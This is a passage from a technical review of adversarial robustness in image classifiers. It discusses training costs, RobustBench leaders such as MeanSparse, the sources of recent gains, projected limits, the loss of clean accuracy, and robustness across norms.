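| Ordinary | 2 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.85 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial training, three steps | 8 | 2.94 | 3.9 |

Most CIFAR-10 studies use ten PGD steps, which would take 22 passes by the same count. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that ten-step training takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Margin methods such as MMA and IMA save little computation, because they also run PGD and then search for the decision boundary.

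One-step adversarial training needs only four passes, fewer than the gradient penalty, but it risks catastrophic overfitting. In the Swin-B experiments, FGSM training with random starts collapsed at epoch 43, while training with the gradient penalty did not. Shortly before the collapse, the FGSM-trained network was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised one under ten-step PGD.

Newer one-step methods try to avoid this failure without a gradient penalty. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes one that adapts the norm used for the FGSM step. On CIFAR-10, it reached 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 42.4% at 8/255. The 8/255 result is well below what multi-step training achieves, but Pan's one-step method with weight resets came close to multi-step training in about half the time. The gradient penalty is therefore one of several ways to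 reduce the computation needed, and nobody appears to have compared it with the newer methods on ImageNet.

### Which networks lead now?

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 RobustBench networks in July 2026. The newest dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the most robust networks.

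*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) led all four rankings that Bunzel studied. It adds a simple operation to networks that other groups have already trained adversarially. The table gives the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack before and after the addition.

| Dataset and budget | Before | After | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 93.6% |
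| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 85.0% | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 59.6% | 62.1% | 78.8% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal signals. It measures the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the training set, then replaces every value within a threshold of the mean with the mean. If a channel has a mean of 2 and a threshold of 0.25, a value of 2.1 becomes 2, while 2.4 stays the same. Amini and colleagues argue that these small variations carry little useful information but can be exploited by an attacker.

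The operation has a derivative of zero wherever it replaces a value, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients. To check for false robustness, they tested an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack rose from 57.4% to 60.3% with MeanSparse, so the benefit did not come only from blocking gradients. An attack adapted to the operation reduced accuracy from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above the original network's 51.6%. They did not run this attack on the record-holding networks, so the last 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points on ImageNet are less certain than the rest.

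### Where did the gains come from?

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from larger networks, better training recipes and synthetic images. The original TRADES network scored 53.1% under AutoAttack. The current record holder also uses the TRADES loss, with a β of 5, but scores 73.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with 300 million different synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 real images in the CIFAR-10 training set. They also used SiLU activations, averaged the weights and softened the labels.

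No single experiment separates all these effects, but two comparisons help. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%. Another network, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.6%, while an earlier one with 267 million parameters reached 70.7% using the same amount of computation. The smaller network did better because it processed more images during training. Extra data also helps margin methods, as DyART's gain from synthetic images showed.

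On ImageNet, extra data played a smaller part. Bunzel reports that 29 of the 30 networks in the ranking used no additional training data. Published adversarially trained networks scored 35.0% with a ResNet-50, 56.2% with Swin-B and 59.6% with the larger Swin-L. Swin-B and Swin-L were trained with the same recipe, but the ResNet-50 was trained with a different one. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also notes that larger models are generally more robust on ImageNet.

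None of the four leading networks uses an explicit margin loss or a penalty on the input gradient. The closest is the TRADES term in the CIFAR-10 leader, which lowers the boundary error without measuring a distance. DyART is listed on RobustBench, more than 11 points below the leader. New methods tend to build on adversarial training. For example, *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on correlations between the network's weights.

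Margin and gradient terms might still be useful at this scale. DyART slightly outperformed TRADES when both used the ordinary training set, and there has been no comparable test of the gradient penalty with hundreds of millions of images.

### How much further can robust accuracy rise?

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to the results of more than 200 training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

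They suspected that some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check, three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. They judged 727 invalid because these looked like another class or no longer showed any clear object. Assuming people would recognise every attacked image that the network got right, average human accuracy would be about 90%.

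The human sample was small and drawn from the research team. But the result supports Balaji and colleagues' observation that a change within the budget can turn one kind of animal into another. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so those images explain only part of its errors.

### The price in clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually report a network's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel added that comparison. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy across the robust networks that could be matched to a published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

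| Dataset and budget | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.0 points |

The figures are approximate because the ordinary and robust networks came from different groups with different training recipes. The Swin-B experiment is a better comparison. In it, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points and the gradient penalty lowered it by 6.4, so the trade-off remained even without attacks in training.

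The loss of clean accuracy from robust training has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The current leading robust network on CIFAR-10 is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary network of any design.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is sometimes unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues describe points on a line whose class changes at regular intervals of length ε. A classifier that follows every change makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can fool it on all of them. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. No classifier can be both accurate and robust here, because the attacker can move any point into the other class.

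For most real images, the classes are probably farther apart than this, which leaves room for better training. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues, whose experiment with images near the boundary appears above, proposed robust alignment adversarial training. They argue that adversarial training should not require a network to treat an image and its attacked versions as identical. They think the network's internal signals should change gradually with the image, as long as the predicted class stays the same.

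The method has two parts. It uses a smaller fixed perturbation for correctly classified images near the boundary, and it adds a consistency term:

1. Make two altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping or mirroring it, and attack each copy.
2. Blend the two attacked copies in some proportion, and compute the network's prediction for the blend.
3. Penalise the difference between this prediction and the same blend of the predictions for the two unattacked copies.

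Wang and colleagues prove that this term regularises the network's derivatives of every order, which relates it to the penalties on slope and curvature. It also resembles ELLE, which penalises nonlinearity in the loss between two nearby points. Wang and colleagues report better clean and robust accuracy than four common baselines on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their method still uses adversarial training, so the results suggest that derivative penalties can supplement it rather than replace it.

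### Robustness to one norm

All these comparisons depend on the norm that limits the attacker. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single colour value by half its range, about 16 times what an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. If the same attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, each value moves by only about 2.3/255, well inside the ℓ∞ limit.

Training against attacks in one norm gives some protection against attacks in the other. Amini and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. Before they added MeanSparse, its accuracy under APGD was 49.1% at that budget and 60.0% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The MMA and IMA networks trained for ℓ2 attacks were a few percentage points more accurate at the same ℓ2 budget, even under the stronger AutoAttack, but they had a different design.

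Protection can be much weaker when the attacker may choose among several norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. A high place in one ranking is therefore weak evidence that a network would resist a different kind of small change.

The same limit applies to gradient penalties. The Swin-B network's penalty used the norm that suits ℓ∞ attacks, and its reported tests all used ℓ∞ budgets, so its robustness to ℓ2 attacks is unknown.
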